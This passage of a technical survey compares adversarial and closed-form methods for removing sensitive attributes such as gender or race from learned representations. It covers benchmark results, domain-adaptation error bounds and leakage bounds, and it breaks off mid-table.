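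The OptNet-ARL paper also includes tests on CelebA, which has 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities. The encoder was ResNet-18, a standard image network, and the attackers had hidden layers of 32 and 16 units.

In one task, the representation had to show whether a person had high cheekbones but hide whether they were smiling. The two attributes have a correlation of 0.45, so some leakage is unavoidable. If each attribute were present in half the photographs, someone could guess whether a person was smiling with 72.5% accuracy from the cheekbone label alone.

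Sadeghi and colleagues trained each method at 11 values of λ and plotted target accuracy against attacker accuracy. Gradient descent-ascent reached only a small part of the trade-off and varied widely between runs. OptNet-ARL gave a steadier and better trade-off. It also trained faster and needed two runs instead of five to produce a reliable encoder.

In the other task, the representation had to show whether a person was smiling but hide their gender. These attributes have a correlation of only 0.02, and every method hid gender without hurting the target task.

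Gradient adversaries can leave sensitive information behind even when the target and the sensitive attribute are nearly independent. This happened on the German data, where the paper also gives a correlation of 0.02, and on Elazar and Goldberg's tweets, which they had balanced so that sentiment revealed nothing about race. Near-independence only means that erasing the sensitive attribute completely would remove little information about the target.

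The compared representations again differ in size. The gradient methods used 128 coordinates, while OptNet-ARL's main result used one. OptNet-ARL was less stable with 128 coordinates than with one, so part of its advantage may come from the smaller representation.

A toy problem avoids this difference. Points cluster around the corners of a square, all red at one corner, all blue at the opposite corner, and evenly mixed at the other two. The encoder must hide a point's color while preserving enough information to reconstruct its position. All methods used two coordinates, and the researchers measured the attacker's squared error instead of its accuracy, which avoids the majority-rate problem. Over five runs, OptNet-ARL had the best trade-off and the least variation. Another kernel worked about as well as the Gaussian one. This is better evidence for kernel adversaries, but the gradient methods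 still used neural networks, so both the type of adversary and the solver changed.

### The spectral method

The spectral method solves for the encoder as well as for a linear adversary and target predictor. Sadeghi and colleagues compared it with neural networks trained by gradient steps. In this table, each cell gives the accuracy on the target first and the attacker's accuracy second:

| Target and hidden attribute | Majority or chance | Gradient adversary | Maximum-entropy adversary | Spectral method |
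|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: income, gender | 67.4% | 84.4%, 67.7% | 84.6%, 65.5% | 84.1%, 67.4% |
| German: credit, age | 81% | 74.4%, 80.2% | 72.5%, 80.0% | 76.3%, 80.9% |
| Extended Yale B: identity, lighting | 20% | 89%, 57% | 89%, 40% | 86%, 20% |

The paper states that the spectral method outperforms all the neural baselines on Adult and German, but on Adult both gradient methods predicted income more accurately than the spectral method. No attacker on either dataset did clearly better than a constant guess. The attackers had two layers with 64 units, larger than OptNet-ARL's.

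Extended Yale B contains photographs of 38 people lit from five directions. The representation had to identify the person and hide the direction of the light. This task produced the largest difference in leakage in any of these experiments. The five directions are equally common, so the majority-rate problem doesn't arise. When the researchers swapped the roles and hid identity instead, the attacker's accuracy was 3%, close to the chance rate of 2.6%.

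The attacker's training data could explain some of the difference, however. The encoder was trained on 190 photographs, one for each person and lighting direction, so identity and lighting were exactly independent. A photograph has far more than 190 pixels, so even a linear encoder could represent each training photograph by identity alone. On Adult and German, the researchers trained attackers on the same records as the encoder. If they did this on Yale B too, the attacker would have had no lighting information to learn from, and its score would be near chance even if the representations of new photographs revealed the lighting. Swapping the training and test photographs gave similar scores but would not remove this problem. Training the attacker on other labeled photographs would be a much better test.

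Each neural baseline also has only a single result. Giving the gradient adversary a heavier weight might have lowered the 57% but also reduced its three-point advantage on identity.

The results on CIFAR-100 were less one-sided. The dataset has 20 broad categories of five classes each, and the task was to predict the category while hiding the class. Knowing the category raises the chance of guessing the class from 1% to 20%. The spectral method with a polynomial kernel had a trade-off comparable to that of the neural baselines, and higher target accuracy. It used features from a pretrained network, while the baselines trained the whole encoder. Both were tested against attackers with two layers of 64 units, a stronger type than the linear adversary in the spectral method.

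The paper comes closest to testing the solver on another toy problem, with four clusters of points. It compares the linear spectral solution with what appears to be the same linear model trained by gradient steps. The two gave similar trade-offs when λ was small, but the exact solution was better at larger values. At λ = 1, attackers against every method had 50% accuracy, which is chance. The exact solver also found the best encoder, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the adversary.

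### A fully fitted logistic adversary

Ferber and colleagues compared the cross-entropy and entropy versions of their fully fitted logistic adversary with the corresponding alternating methods. Besides Adult and German, they used COMPAS (criminal records labeled with race) and Health (insurance claims from about 60,000 patients in nine age groups). For German, they used gender as the sensitive attribute this time.

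They ran five seeds at each of five penalty weights from 0.1 to 1,000. For each method, they reported the highest target accuracy among the results that kept a new logistic regression attacker below a cutoff. These are the results at the strictest cutoffs, with a dash where no result qualified:

| Dataset and attacker cutoff | No adversary | Alternating, cross-entropy | Fully fitted, cross-entropy | Alternating, entropy | Fully fitted, entropy |
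|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 98% | – | – | 70.1% | – | 70.1% |
| Health, 30% | – | – | 81.7% | 74.9% | 82.0% |
| Adult, 68% | 82.2% | 81.6% | 82.5% | 81.9% | 81.9% |
| German, 90% | 69.3% | 69.7% | 72.0% | 70.7% | 73.3% |

The fully fitted adversary beat its alternating counterpart in 45 of 48 comparisons. The 48 include comparisons at the looser cutoffs and at the cutoffs for fairness of decisions. This count overstates the evidence because results at different cutoffs often come from the same run.

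The three comparisons that the fully fitted versions lost were all at the strictest limits on demographic parity, the difference between groups in the rate of positive predictions. On Health, with a limit of 0.40, the alternating methods had accuracies of 70.8% and 70.7%. The fully fitted entropy version had 68.8%, and the cross-entropy version never met the limit. On Adult, with a limit of 0.10, the fully fitted entropy version was less accurate, at 80.1% against 81.5%, while the cross-entropy version won narrowly.

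Meeting the attacker cutoffs is weak evidence of erasure on most of these datasets. On COMPAS, a representation can meet the strictest cutoff even if an attacker identifies race from it with almost 98% accuracy. On Adult, even the network trained without an adversary met the strictest cutoff, and it predicted income better than the fully fitted entropy version.

The best evidence of reduced leakage comes from Health, where only the fully fitted adversaries kept the attacker's accuracy below 30% without a large loss of target accuracy. But this advantage is only a small reduction in the attacker's accuracy, because the network without an adversary met the next cutoff, 32%, with a target accuracy of 81.8%.

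Choosing the highest score also favors a method whose results vary more. Every German score is a multiple of 1/300, which suggests that the table shows individual runs on 300 test records rather than averages over seeds. If so, the fully fitted entropy version's 2.7-point advantage on German is a difference of eight records.

### Direct evidence about stability

Usman and colleagues measured how often training worked across many settings. They trained a classifier on photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and adapted it to handwritten digits (MNIST) without using MNIST labels. All the adversaries were linear. After 40 passes through the data, the following shares of runs classified MNIST digits better than the unadapted classifier did:

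| Training objective | Runs that beat the unadapted classifier |
|---|---|
| Dual of the logistic adversary | 52.3% |
| Wasserstein adversary, trained by gradient steps | 21.5% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) | 17.1% |
| ADDA, a standard method with an alternating adversary | 6.9% |

Runs with the dual often stayed near their best accuracy, while runs with the other methods slowly became less accurate. This is useful in domain adaptation, where there are no target labels for deciding when to stop training. The researchers tuned settings on the test data and then built a larger grid around them, so the percentages depend on that grid. They measure how well each method tolerates poor settings, not how well it works with the best ones.

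Avoiding a game between an encoder and an adversary was evidently not enough to make training reliable, which complicates the explanation for the dual's success. MMD is computed with a formula and so avoids the game, but it succeeded less often than the Wasserstein adversary. The experiment also doesn't show whether a new attacker could still tell the two sources apart.

Klochkov and colleagues tested *Deep Concept Removal*, which keeps linear adversaries close to their optimum, on data with misleading correlations. They compared it with ordinary training and with two methods for improving accuracy on neglected groups. Just Train Twice gives extra weight to examples that a first model got wrong, and Group DRO uses group labels to reduce the worst group's error. These are accuracies on the worst-performing group, averaged over five seeds:

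| Method | CelebA, hair color | Waterbirds | Colored digits | Striped digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 0.2% | 93.0% |
| Just Train Twice | 81.1% | 86.0% | 71.5% | 91.1% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 72.7% | 96.0% |
| *Deep Concept Removal* | 83.9% | 68.2% | 57.4% | 96.5% |

None of the alternatives uses an alternating adversary, so we can't tell from these results whether an optimal adversary is better than a gradient one. However, they show that a nearly optimal adversary can still give poor or erratic results. The method did much worse than ordinary training on Waterbirds, where the background misleadingly suggests the type of bird, and its standard deviation on the colored digits was 16.8 points.

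In an experiment on the striped digits, the training digits had stripes that revealed the answer, and the test digits had no stripes. With an adversary on the last layer only, one network's accuracy reached 96% and then fell as training continued. Adding an adversary to a wider, earlier layer raised accuracy to about 98%. Solving the adversary well may therefore help little if it is applied to only one layer.

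Klochkov and colleagues measured leakage in one case, a classifier that distinguishes photographs of professors from photographs of primary school teachers. After removal, a linear classifier predicted gender from the last layer no better than chance. They didn't report results for nonlinear attackers.

### What changed besides the solver

In most of these experiments, the optimal and gradient methods differed in more than how well they solved the adversary:

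| Optimal method | Other differences from the gradient method | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OptNet-ARL | Kernel adversary instead of a neural network, ridge penalty, sometimes representation size | Stability and leakage |
| Spectral method | Linear adversary, different encoder, exact solution for the encoder | Leakage |
| Fully fitted logistic adversary | Ridge penalty, derivative through the adversary's solution | Leakage to a logistic attacker |
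| Dual logistic adversary | Form of the loss, ridge penalty | Stability |

The ridge penalty alone can make a circling game converge, as in the earlier xy example, so better stability doesn't prove that exact solving caused it. The cross-entropy version of the fully fitted logistic adversary comes closest to isolating the effect of exact solving, because the derivative through the solution adds very little there. Its clearest reduction in leakage is on Health, and that reduction is small.

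### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer comparisons haven't settled the question. In November 2026, Mogharabin and colleagues included LEACE, which has a formula, and R-LACE, which plays a linear game by gradient steps, as baselines for their own method. They applied both to the same features, but neither was consistently better:

| Measure | No erasure | LEACE | R-LACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies: largest gap between genders in correct predictions for any profession | 47.3 points | 45.2 | 46.8 |
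| Tweets: the same gap between racial groups for any sentiment | 25.6 points | 26.3 | 23.9 |
| CelebA: accuracy for the worst combination of gender and age | 87.7% | 86.3% | 88.5% |
| Image segmentation: gap in boundary error between combined groups | 30.7 | 6.0 | 17.0 |

These figures measure the fairness of predictions, not leakage. LEACE and R-LACE also transform the features differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the solver.

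*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) compares adversarial debiasing with a penalty computed from a formula, using the Adult dataset. The difference between men and women in the rate of positive predictions was 16.3 ± 7.5 percentage points with the adversary and 2.1 ± 0.9 with the penalty. Accuracy was also lower with the adversary, at 81.6% compared with 83.0%. These results agree with older evidence that gradient adversaries are erratic, but they again measure the classifier's decisions rather than the information left in the representation.

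Sinigaglia and colleagues measured leakage on Adult, using scores on which a random guess gets 50%. Against three earlier methods, logistic regression attackers scored between 67% and 72%, while deep networks scored between 75% and 85%. The deep networks scored about 57% against two formula-based penalties that Sinigaglia and colleagues had designed. The small attackers in the OptNet-ARL experiments could therefore have missed a lot of leakage, although this comparison doesn't include OptNet-ARL itself.

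### An experiment that varies only the solver

A cleaner experiment would use one type of adversary with an exact solution, such as ridge regression on 500 random Fourier features. Every method would have the same encoder, representation size, ridge penalty, starting weights and sequence of batches. The methods would differ only in whether the adversary takes one, five or fifty gradient steps before each encoder update, or is solved exactly.

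Each adversary should also train on the same data. An adversary that keeps its weights between batches has in effect trained on the whole dataset, whereas OptNet-ARL's adversary is fit only to the current batch. With 500 features, solving the adversary on all 45,222 Adult records takes roughly 11 billion multiplications per step, which is practical on a modern graphics processor. The encoder's penalty should be exactly the objective that the adversary minimizes, so that the envelope theorem applies. Whitening the representation would stop the encoder from weakening the adversary by shrinking z.

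The researchers would record the gap between each adversary's loss and the exact minimum throughout training. They would then train new attackers on records not used to train the encoder and report balanced accuracy and AUC. For photographs, they should also choose the attackers' settings using people absent from the attackers' training data. In *TEMPER* (2026), which removes attributes from face recognition embeddings, neural attackers fitted the people in their training data closely but did much worse on new people, because each person's gender is the same in every photograph and the embeddings still reveal identity.

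Five seeds are too few to detect differences of this size. If balanced accuracy has a standard deviation of four points across runs, detecting a two-point difference 80% of the time at the 5% significance level takes about 63 runs per method. Pairing runs that share a seed may reduce that number.

At least one attacker should be the same type of model as the adversary and fully fitted. If its accuracy falls as the adversary gets closer to its optimum, then solving the adversary more accurately removes information that the gradient method leaves behind. The other attackers should be stronger models, such as boosted trees and deep networks. If their accuracy stays the same as the adversary gets closer to its optimum, then the type of adversary, rather than the solver, limits how much information is removed.

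## Is a stronger adversary always better?

A stronger adversary, either from a richer class or closer to its optimum, finds leaks that a weaker one misses. But it can also leave the encoder with almost no gradient to learn from, and removing all the information it can detect may increase errors on the task. The theory is clearest in domain adaptation, where a theorem relates the adversary's success to the errors that the designer cares about.

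### The domain-adaptation bound

Let S be the source domain, which has labels, and T the new domain, which has none. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, start from a 2007 theorem by Ben-David and colleagues. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it states that any target predictor h in a class H has an error rate on the new domain of at most

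$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+d(S,T)+\lambda^{*},\qquad d(S,T)=\sup_{A}\,\big|P_S(z\in A)-P_T(z\in A)\big| .$$

The joint error λ*, which is unrelated to the adversary's weight λ, is the lowest sum of the two domains' error rates that any single predictor in H can reach. Each set A contains the representations on which two particular predictors in H disagree, and the divergence d is the largest difference between the domains over all such sets.

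The proof is short. Let h* be the predictor with the lowest joint error. On the new domain, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree there at most d more often than on the source, and on the source they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these rates gives the bound. (Zhao and colleagues print a factor of ½ before the divergence, which belongs to an older definition that is twice as large.)

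The adversary searches for the set A whose probability differs most between the groups. By the earlier relation between balanced accuracy and group differences, the divergence d equals 2 × (best balanced accuracy) − 1. In one of Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, the training adversary's accuracy of 49% would suggest a divergence near zero, but the later attacker's 56% implies a divergence of at least 0.12.

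Restricting the class of adversaries also understates the divergence. Zhao and colleagues point out that if the adversary can only give constant answers, the divergence between any two domains is zero. Suppose every source image has z = 0, while half the new images have z = −1 and half have z = +1. An adversary with a single threshold finds a difference of 0.5, and one that can pick out an interval finds 1. The bound requires the interval even if the target predictor uses only a threshold, because two threshold predictors disagree on the interval between their thresholds. An adversary of the same type as the target predictor can therefore be too weak.

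Acuna and colleagues state the bound for a broader family of divergences, each of which is also a supremum over classifiers. In *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018) similarly note that an adversary that has not reached its optimum gives only a lower bound on the mutual information, so they suggest that "over-training" the adversary might help. *Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training* (2020) supports this in theory, because making many adversary updates for each update of the other network amounts to slow gradient descent on the true divergence if the adversary is flexible enough.

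### How a perfect adversary can stop the encoder from learning

*Free Lunch for Domain Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a problem with this advice. Against an unrestricted, optimal adversary with cross-entropy loss, the encoder minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the domains. This divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and log 2, its maximum, when they don't overlap. Moving two non-overlapping distributions closer together leaves it at log 2 until they overlap, so the encoder's gradient is zero for any λ.

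A logistic adversary shows how the gradient disappears. Let every source image have z = −1 and every new image z = +1, and let the adversary have weight w. The gradient that reaches each representation has size w(1 − σ(w)), where σ(w) is the probability that the adversary gives to the correct domain:

| Adversary's weight w | Probability of the correct domain | Size of the encoder's gradient |
|---|---|---|
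| 1 | 73.1% | 0.269 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.033 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.0005 |

The adversary classifies every image correctly in all three rows, but as it grows more confident, the encoder loses its training signal. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Adversarial Residual Transform Networks* (2018) attributes the instability of domain-adversarial training, and its sensitivity to the starting weights, to vanishing gradients.

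In the example, a ridge penalty of 0.05w² prevents this. The optimal weight is then about 1.6 and the gradient is about 0.27, close to its largest possible value. The danger therefore comes from letting the adversary become arbitrarily confident, not from solving it exactly.

Zhang and colleagues propose label smoothing, which trains the adversary to give the correct domain a probability γ, such as 90%, instead of 100%. Average accuracy on a set of rotated digits rose from 52.1% to 62.1%, and accuracy for the worst-performing group in a set of online comments rose from 61.7% to 65.9%. They explain that smoothing in effect replaces the two distributions with overlapping mixtures of them. But if the original distributions don't overlap, the divergence between the mixtures is also constant, at log 2 minus the entropy of a choice with probabilities γ and 1 − γ, so an unrestricted adversary at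 its exact optimum would still give no gradient. The gains more likely come from making imperfect adversaries less confident.

Finite data create a second problem for unrestricted adversaries, which can tell apart any two samples by memorizing them. Zhang and colleagues cite a case in which the true divergence between two high-dimensional distributions is zero but the estimate is log 2. For a limited class, they bound the estimation error of d with probability 1 − δ by

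$$4\sqrt{\frac{v\log(2n)+\log(2/\delta)}{n}},$$

where n is the number of examples in the smaller domain and v is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. A linear adversary on nine coordinates has v = 10. With 45,222 examples per domain and 95% confidence, the bound is about 0.20. With 999 coordinates it is about 2.0, which is useless because d never exceeds 1.

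### Experiments that vary the adversary

Experimental results conflict on whether strengthening the adversary helps. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (2021) trained encoders on colored digits and varied the number of adversary steps before each encoder step. More steps made training more stable and improved performance, and the main experiments used 64. The computation needed for training grows in proportion to the number of steps.

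*EmbeddGAN* (2026) reports the opposite for image generation, where an embedding network plays a role like the adversary's. The quality measure is FID, a distance between generated and real images, so lower is better:

| Embedding-network steps per generator step | FID |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29.29 |
| 3 | 43.15 |
| 5 | 47.54 |
| 10 | 131.36 |

The paper attributes this to the embedding network getting too far ahead to give a useful signal. The digit experiments used spectral normalization, which limits how sharply the adversary's output can change, and this may have kept the gradients useful through 64 steps. Generated and real images also probably overlap less at the start of training than the representations of two groups do.

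The learning rate complicates such comparisons. In a toy model, Zhang and colleagues find that alternating training converges near an equilibrium only if the learning rate is at most proportional to 1/√(n_d n_e), where n_d and n_e are the numbers of adversary and encoder steps in each round. Going from one adversary step to 64 would cut the maximum rate by a factor of eight. Researchers who add adversary steps without retuning the rate could therefore blame an overly strong adversary for a failure caused by too high a learning rate.

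The adversary's capacity had little effect in *Gotta Adapt 'Em All* (2018), which adapted a car-recognition network. Accuracy was 58.4% with a linear adversary and 59.1%, 60.0%, 59.2% and 59.5% with one to four hidden layers. The reported spreads were 0.6 to 0.8 points, so the results give little reason to prefer one depth over another. *Unsupervised domain adaptation in brain lesion segmentation with adversarial networks* (2016) varied the weight on the adversarial term instead. Final accuracy on the new scans was fairly stable for weights from 0.05 to 1, and a larger weight did not guarantee better results.

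None of these experiments measured what a new attacker could recover. Where Elazar and Goldberg did measure it, wider adversaries had no consistent benefit.

An evaluator can use a stronger attacker without any of these training problems, but the attacker can overfit. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) retested image encoders with a wider, deeper attacker trained ten times as long. On photographs of faces, measured leakage rose from 0.552 to 0.571 for an encoder trained with the maximum-entropy objective, but fell from 0.552 to 0.535 for the paper's own method. The paper acknowledges that the larger attacker can overfit when little information is left. Since the original attacker had already reached 0.552 on both encoders, the better estimate for each encoder is the higher of its two scores. Using those estimates reduces the gap between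 the methods from 3.6 points to 1.9.

### When identical representations force errors

Now suppose that the encoder defeats every possible adversary, so that z has the same distribution in both domains. If positives make up 50% of the source and 80% of the new domain, this success guarantees errors. Any target predictor must answer "positive" equally often in both domains, at some rate p. Its error rate is at least |p − 0.5| on the source and |0.8 − p| on the new domain, because getting the share of positives wrong takes at least that many wrong answers. Therefore

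$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T\;\ge\;|p-0.5|+|0.8-p|\;\ge\;0.3 .$$

A predictor that makes no errors on the source is wrong on at least 30% of the new domain.

Zhao and colleagues proved a lower bound of this kind in 2019 using the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the label distributions, but in this example it guarantees a total of only about 0.037. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves the stronger bound for fairness, where the domains are two groups of people. In the Adult data, about 31% of men and 11% of women have high incomes. If z reveals nothing about gender, the error rates for men and women must add up to at least 20 percentage points. Overall error could still be as low as 6.5% if all the errors were on women, who make up about a third of the data. Zhao and Gordon warn that a low overall error can hide a large error in the smaller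 group.

Partial removal relaxes the limit. If d is the largest difference between the two domains in the probability of any set of representations, the rates of positive answers can differ by up to d, and the two error rates must add up to at least 0.3 − d. For a predictor to make no errors in either domain, the representation must therefore let an attacker identify the domain with at least 65% balanced accuracy. A weak adversary might improve performance on the new domain by leaving this information in place. That is useful in domain adaptation, where nobody needs to hide the domain, but when s is gender, it lets an attacker infer gender from the representation.

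Zhao and colleagues tested the prediction with a gradient reversal layer on three digit datasets with different label distributions. Accuracy on the new domain rose in fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. The decline fits the theory, but unstable training could also cause it, and they didn't report how the divergence changed.

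Exact invariance can fail even when the label shares are equal. In another example by Zhao and colleagues, source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −½ are positive. New inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ are positive. The rule "positive between −½ and 1½" classifies both domains correctly. An encoder that adds 1 to source inputs and subtracts 1 from new ones makes the two distributions identical, both spread evenly between 0 and 1. Positives now lie in the upper half of this range for source inputs and the lower half for new ones. Every predictor is therefore wrong about each encoded value z in exactly one domain, so its two error rates add up to 1.

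No adversary can detect this failure from z alone, because the distributions of z are the same. The encoder has reduced d to zero by raising λ* from 0 to 1, and the designer cannot measure λ* without labels from the new domain.

### Aligning each class separately

One reply is to match the domains within each class instead of overall. In *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) require z to have the same distribution in both domains among positives, and likewise among negatives. This condition allows a perfect predictor even when the share of positives differs between domains. They prove that the two domains' error rates then add up to at most twice the source error rate of the worst-predicted class.

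The new domain has no labels, so they reweight the source. In the example, each source positive gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each negative 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The adversary then compares the new domain with a source that also has 80% positives. To estimate the weights, the designer counts predictions. Suppose the target predictor is right about 90% of each class and answers "positive" for 74% of the new domain. The weights must satisfy

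$$0.45\,w_1+0.05\,w_0=0.74,\qquad 0.05\,w_1+0.45\,w_0=0.26,$$

which gives w₁ = 1.6 and w₀ = 0.4.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues report large improvements over the unweighted methods when label shares differ greatly between domains, but the equations give the right weights only if the classes are already aligned. Matching the new domain to the reweighted source also aligns the classes only under further conditions, such as each class occupying its own region of the representation in both domains. In Zhao and colleagues' example with reversed labels, the estimated weights are both 1 and the distributions match, yet a predictor that is perfect on the source is wrong on every input from the new domain.

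Giving the adversary more information is not enough to remove the limit either. Some methods give it the target predictor's outputs along with z, and Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that the Jensen–Shannon bound also holds for these methods.

### Adversaries that rely on task features

An adversary can also predict the attribute from the wrong features. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, study removal methods that find an attribute by training a classifier for it. They want to remove only the features that the attribute causes and keep task features, even those that predict the attribute.

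They deliberately make the classifier's job easy. The representation stores gender and profession in separate coordinates, and the gender coordinate alone identifies gender without error. The classifier can still end up using profession, as in this example with four equally large groups:

| Group | Gender feature | Profession feature |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the women | 1 | 1 |
| The other women | 3 | −1 |
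| Half of the men | −1 | −1 |
| The other men | −3 | 1 |

Profession is unrelated to gender overall. A classifier that uses only the gender feature has a margin of 1, which is the distance from its decision boundary to the nearest people. Their gender features are 1 and −1, and among them the profession feature also separates women from men. Giving profession some weight therefore increases their distance from the boundary. It brings the people at 3 and −3 closer, but they start farther away. The classifier with the largest margin weights both features equally and has a margin of about 1.41.

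Kumar and colleagues' proof uses the same idea. If the task features separate the attribute's classes on the examples nearest the boundary, tilting the classifier slightly towards those features always increases the margin. The lemma applies to classifiers trained to maximize the margin. Logistic regression without a penalty also approaches the largest margin on separable data.

INLP then damages the task because it deletes the classifier's direction. After one round on these four groups, only the difference between the two features remains. It is 0 or −4 for women and 0 or 4 for men, so it still reveals gender for half of them and no longer indicates profession cleanly. A second round deletes this difference too, which leaves nothing. LEACE would keep the profession feature in this example because it uses covariances instead of a classifier's weights.

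Kumar and colleagues study adversarial training with a linear layer on top of a frozen representation, a linear target predictor and a linear adversary. They compare a layer that removes the gender feature with one that keeps some of it. Under similar assumptions, the second layer gives the target predictor a larger margin, but the adversary is equally accurate on both, so its accuracy can't be used to distinguish them.

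The layer that keeps gender scores better on the training objective if two more conditions hold. Gender and profession labels must agree on the examples nearest the clean target predictor's boundary, and using gender must help the target predictor more than it helps the adversary. This theorem's objective weights both losses equally, so a larger weight on the adversary's loss might reverse the result.

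In experiments, Kumar and colleagues used the language model RoBERTa on three text datasets, without imposing these assumptions. The tasks and attributes were:

- whether one sentence contradicts another, with negation words as the attribute
- whether a tweet mentions another user, with the author's gender as the attribute
- a tweet's sentiment, with the author's race as the attribute

They started INLP from target predictors trained not to use the attribute, which a good removal method should leave alone. On the contradiction task, accuracy eventually fell to random guessing at every nonzero level of association between the task and the attribute. On the tweets, it fell below 60%. The target predictors were frozen, so part of the drop may have occurred because their weights no longer fit the altered representation.

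To test adversarial training, they compared the resulting predictor with one known not to use the attribute, measuring the accuracy of both on examples that break the usual association. Adversarial training reduced reliance on negation words, but substantial reliance remained. It did not significantly reduce reliance on the attribute in either set of tweets. When they started from a predictor that hardly used negation words, adversarial training made it rely on them more.

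Whether these count as failures depends partly on how failure is defined. If profession and gender are associated, a representation independent of gender must lose some information about profession, which Kumar and colleagues count as damage. Hiding gender and merely stopping a predictor from relying on it require different objectives.

### Two ways to infer the attribute

He and colleagues make a similar distinction for privacy, between imputation and conditional leakage. In imputation, an attacker infers the sensitive attribute from the task label alone, for example by guessing that a patient with a collapsed lung has a chest tube. Conditional leakage is what an attacker can learn from z about the attribute among people with the same task label. A hospital that shares embeddings for diagnosing collapsed lungs has to permit imputation, but it can try to prevent conditional leakage.

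He and colleagues prove that when the task and the attribute are associated, linear erasure cannot prevent both and keep a linear task signal. For a yes-or-no target y, let q be the share of people with y = 1. Among people with a given y, let c_y be the covariance between z and s, μ_y the average z, and r_y the share with s = 1. The total covariance is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(z,s)=(1-q)\,c_0+q\,c_1+q(1-q)(r_1-r_0)(\mu_1-\mu_0).$$

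Linear guardedness over the whole population makes the left side zero, and linear guardedness within each task group makes c₀ and c₁ zero. If both hold, the last term must also be zero. Then either s is equally common in both task groups, so it is not associated with the task, or the task groups have the same average z, so a linear predictor cannot distinguish them.

Nonlinear erasure has the same conflict. If y and s are associated and z is fully independent of s, then any z that is informative about y also reveals information about s to someone who knows y. A perfect adversary that ignores the task label therefore guarantees conditional leakage in any useful representation. Such leakage can also occur when y and s are not associated. For example, if y and s are independent coin flips and z equals 1 exactly when they differ, z alone reveals nothing about s, but z and y together determine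 s.

The method that He and colleagues propose, task-conditional LEACE, keeps LEACE's formula but changes the directions that it removes:

$$r(z)=z-\Sigma^{1/2}P_C\,\Sigma^{-1/2}(z-\mu).$$

Here P_C projects onto the space spanned by Σ^{−1/2}c₀ and Σ^{−1/2}c₁, so the method removes at most two directions. The hospital needs both labels to fit the formula, but can then apply it to new patients without knowing their diagnoses. The method makes linear prediction of s impossible within each task group of the data used for fitting. By design, it leaves the association that comes through the task.

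They tested it on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. About 88% of images with a chest tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one. Knowing the diagnosis alone gives an AUC of 0.886 for the tube. These are the AUCs with embeddings from RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays:

| | No erasure | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube: attacker sees only z | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
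| Tube: attacker also knows the diagnosis, scored within diagnosis groups | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Collapsed lung: linear predictor | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung: neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

Task-conditional LEACE avoided 76% of the loss that LEACE caused for linear diagnosis, with about the same conditional leakage. Testing z alone would wrongly rank task-conditional LEACE as leakier, because imputation would count as leakage. LEACE also made collapsed lungs harder for the linear predictor to detect in patients with a tube than in patients without one. Neither method offers much privacy against a nonlinear attacker, whose AUC within diagnosis groups is about 0.77, far above the chance level of 0.5.

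Another defense subtracts the overall average difference between people with and without a tube. Compared with no erasure, it raised a neural attacker's AUC within diagnosis groups by 0.066 to 0.142, depending on the embedding network.

He and colleagues also tested 85 pairs of attributes in the CelebA photographs with four embedding networks. After LEACE, attackers who knew the task attribute still had average AUCs of 0.860 to 0.900 within task groups. LEACE removed only 2.7% to 8.5% of the conditional leakage. For the third of pairs with the strongest associations, task-conditional LEACE avoided about two thirds of the linear task loss in comparisons between people who differ in the sensitive attribute. Across all 85 pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. For the most weakly associated pairs, task-conditional LEACE was slightly worse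 than LEACE, perhaps because it removes up to two directions instead of one.

The hospital evidence covers a single pair of labels, and few images show a tube without a collapsed lung. About 100 such images were available to estimate one of the directions to remove from the 768-dimensional embeddings, so the guarantee is only approximate for new patients.

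## Can leakage be bounded for every possible attacker?

A failed attack does not limit how much a better attacker could learn. *TEMPER* expresses this through mutual information. If an attacker's average log loss is L, then z contains at least H(s) − L of information about s, where H(s) is the average log loss of an attacker who knows only how common each group is. If L is no lower than H(s), the attack does not show that z leaks anything. An upper limit on leakage requires a bound on the best possible attacker's performance, which a designer can find for some encoders.

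### The best attacker's score

Let p₀(z) and p₁(z) be the probabilities of representation z among men and among women. The best attacker guesses "woman" wherever p₁ is larger and "man" elsewhere. Its balanced accuracy is

$$BA^{*}=\tfrac12\sum_z\max\big(p_0(z),p_1(z)\big)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,TV,\qquad TV=\tfrac12\sum_z\big|p_0(z)-p_1(z)\big| .$$

The second step holds because the larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half their difference, and each group's probabilities add up to 1. TV is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the groups in the probability of any set of representations.

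The same number limits every decision that anyone could base on z. As in the earlier interview example, the gap between the groups' acceptance rates is 2BA − 1, where BA is the balanced accuracy of the decision rule, or of its reverse, as a guess of gender. No rule can beat the best attacker, so the demographic-parity gap of every classifier built on z is at most

$$2\,BA^{*}-1=TV .$$

Take an encoder that puts each person into one of three cells:

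| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
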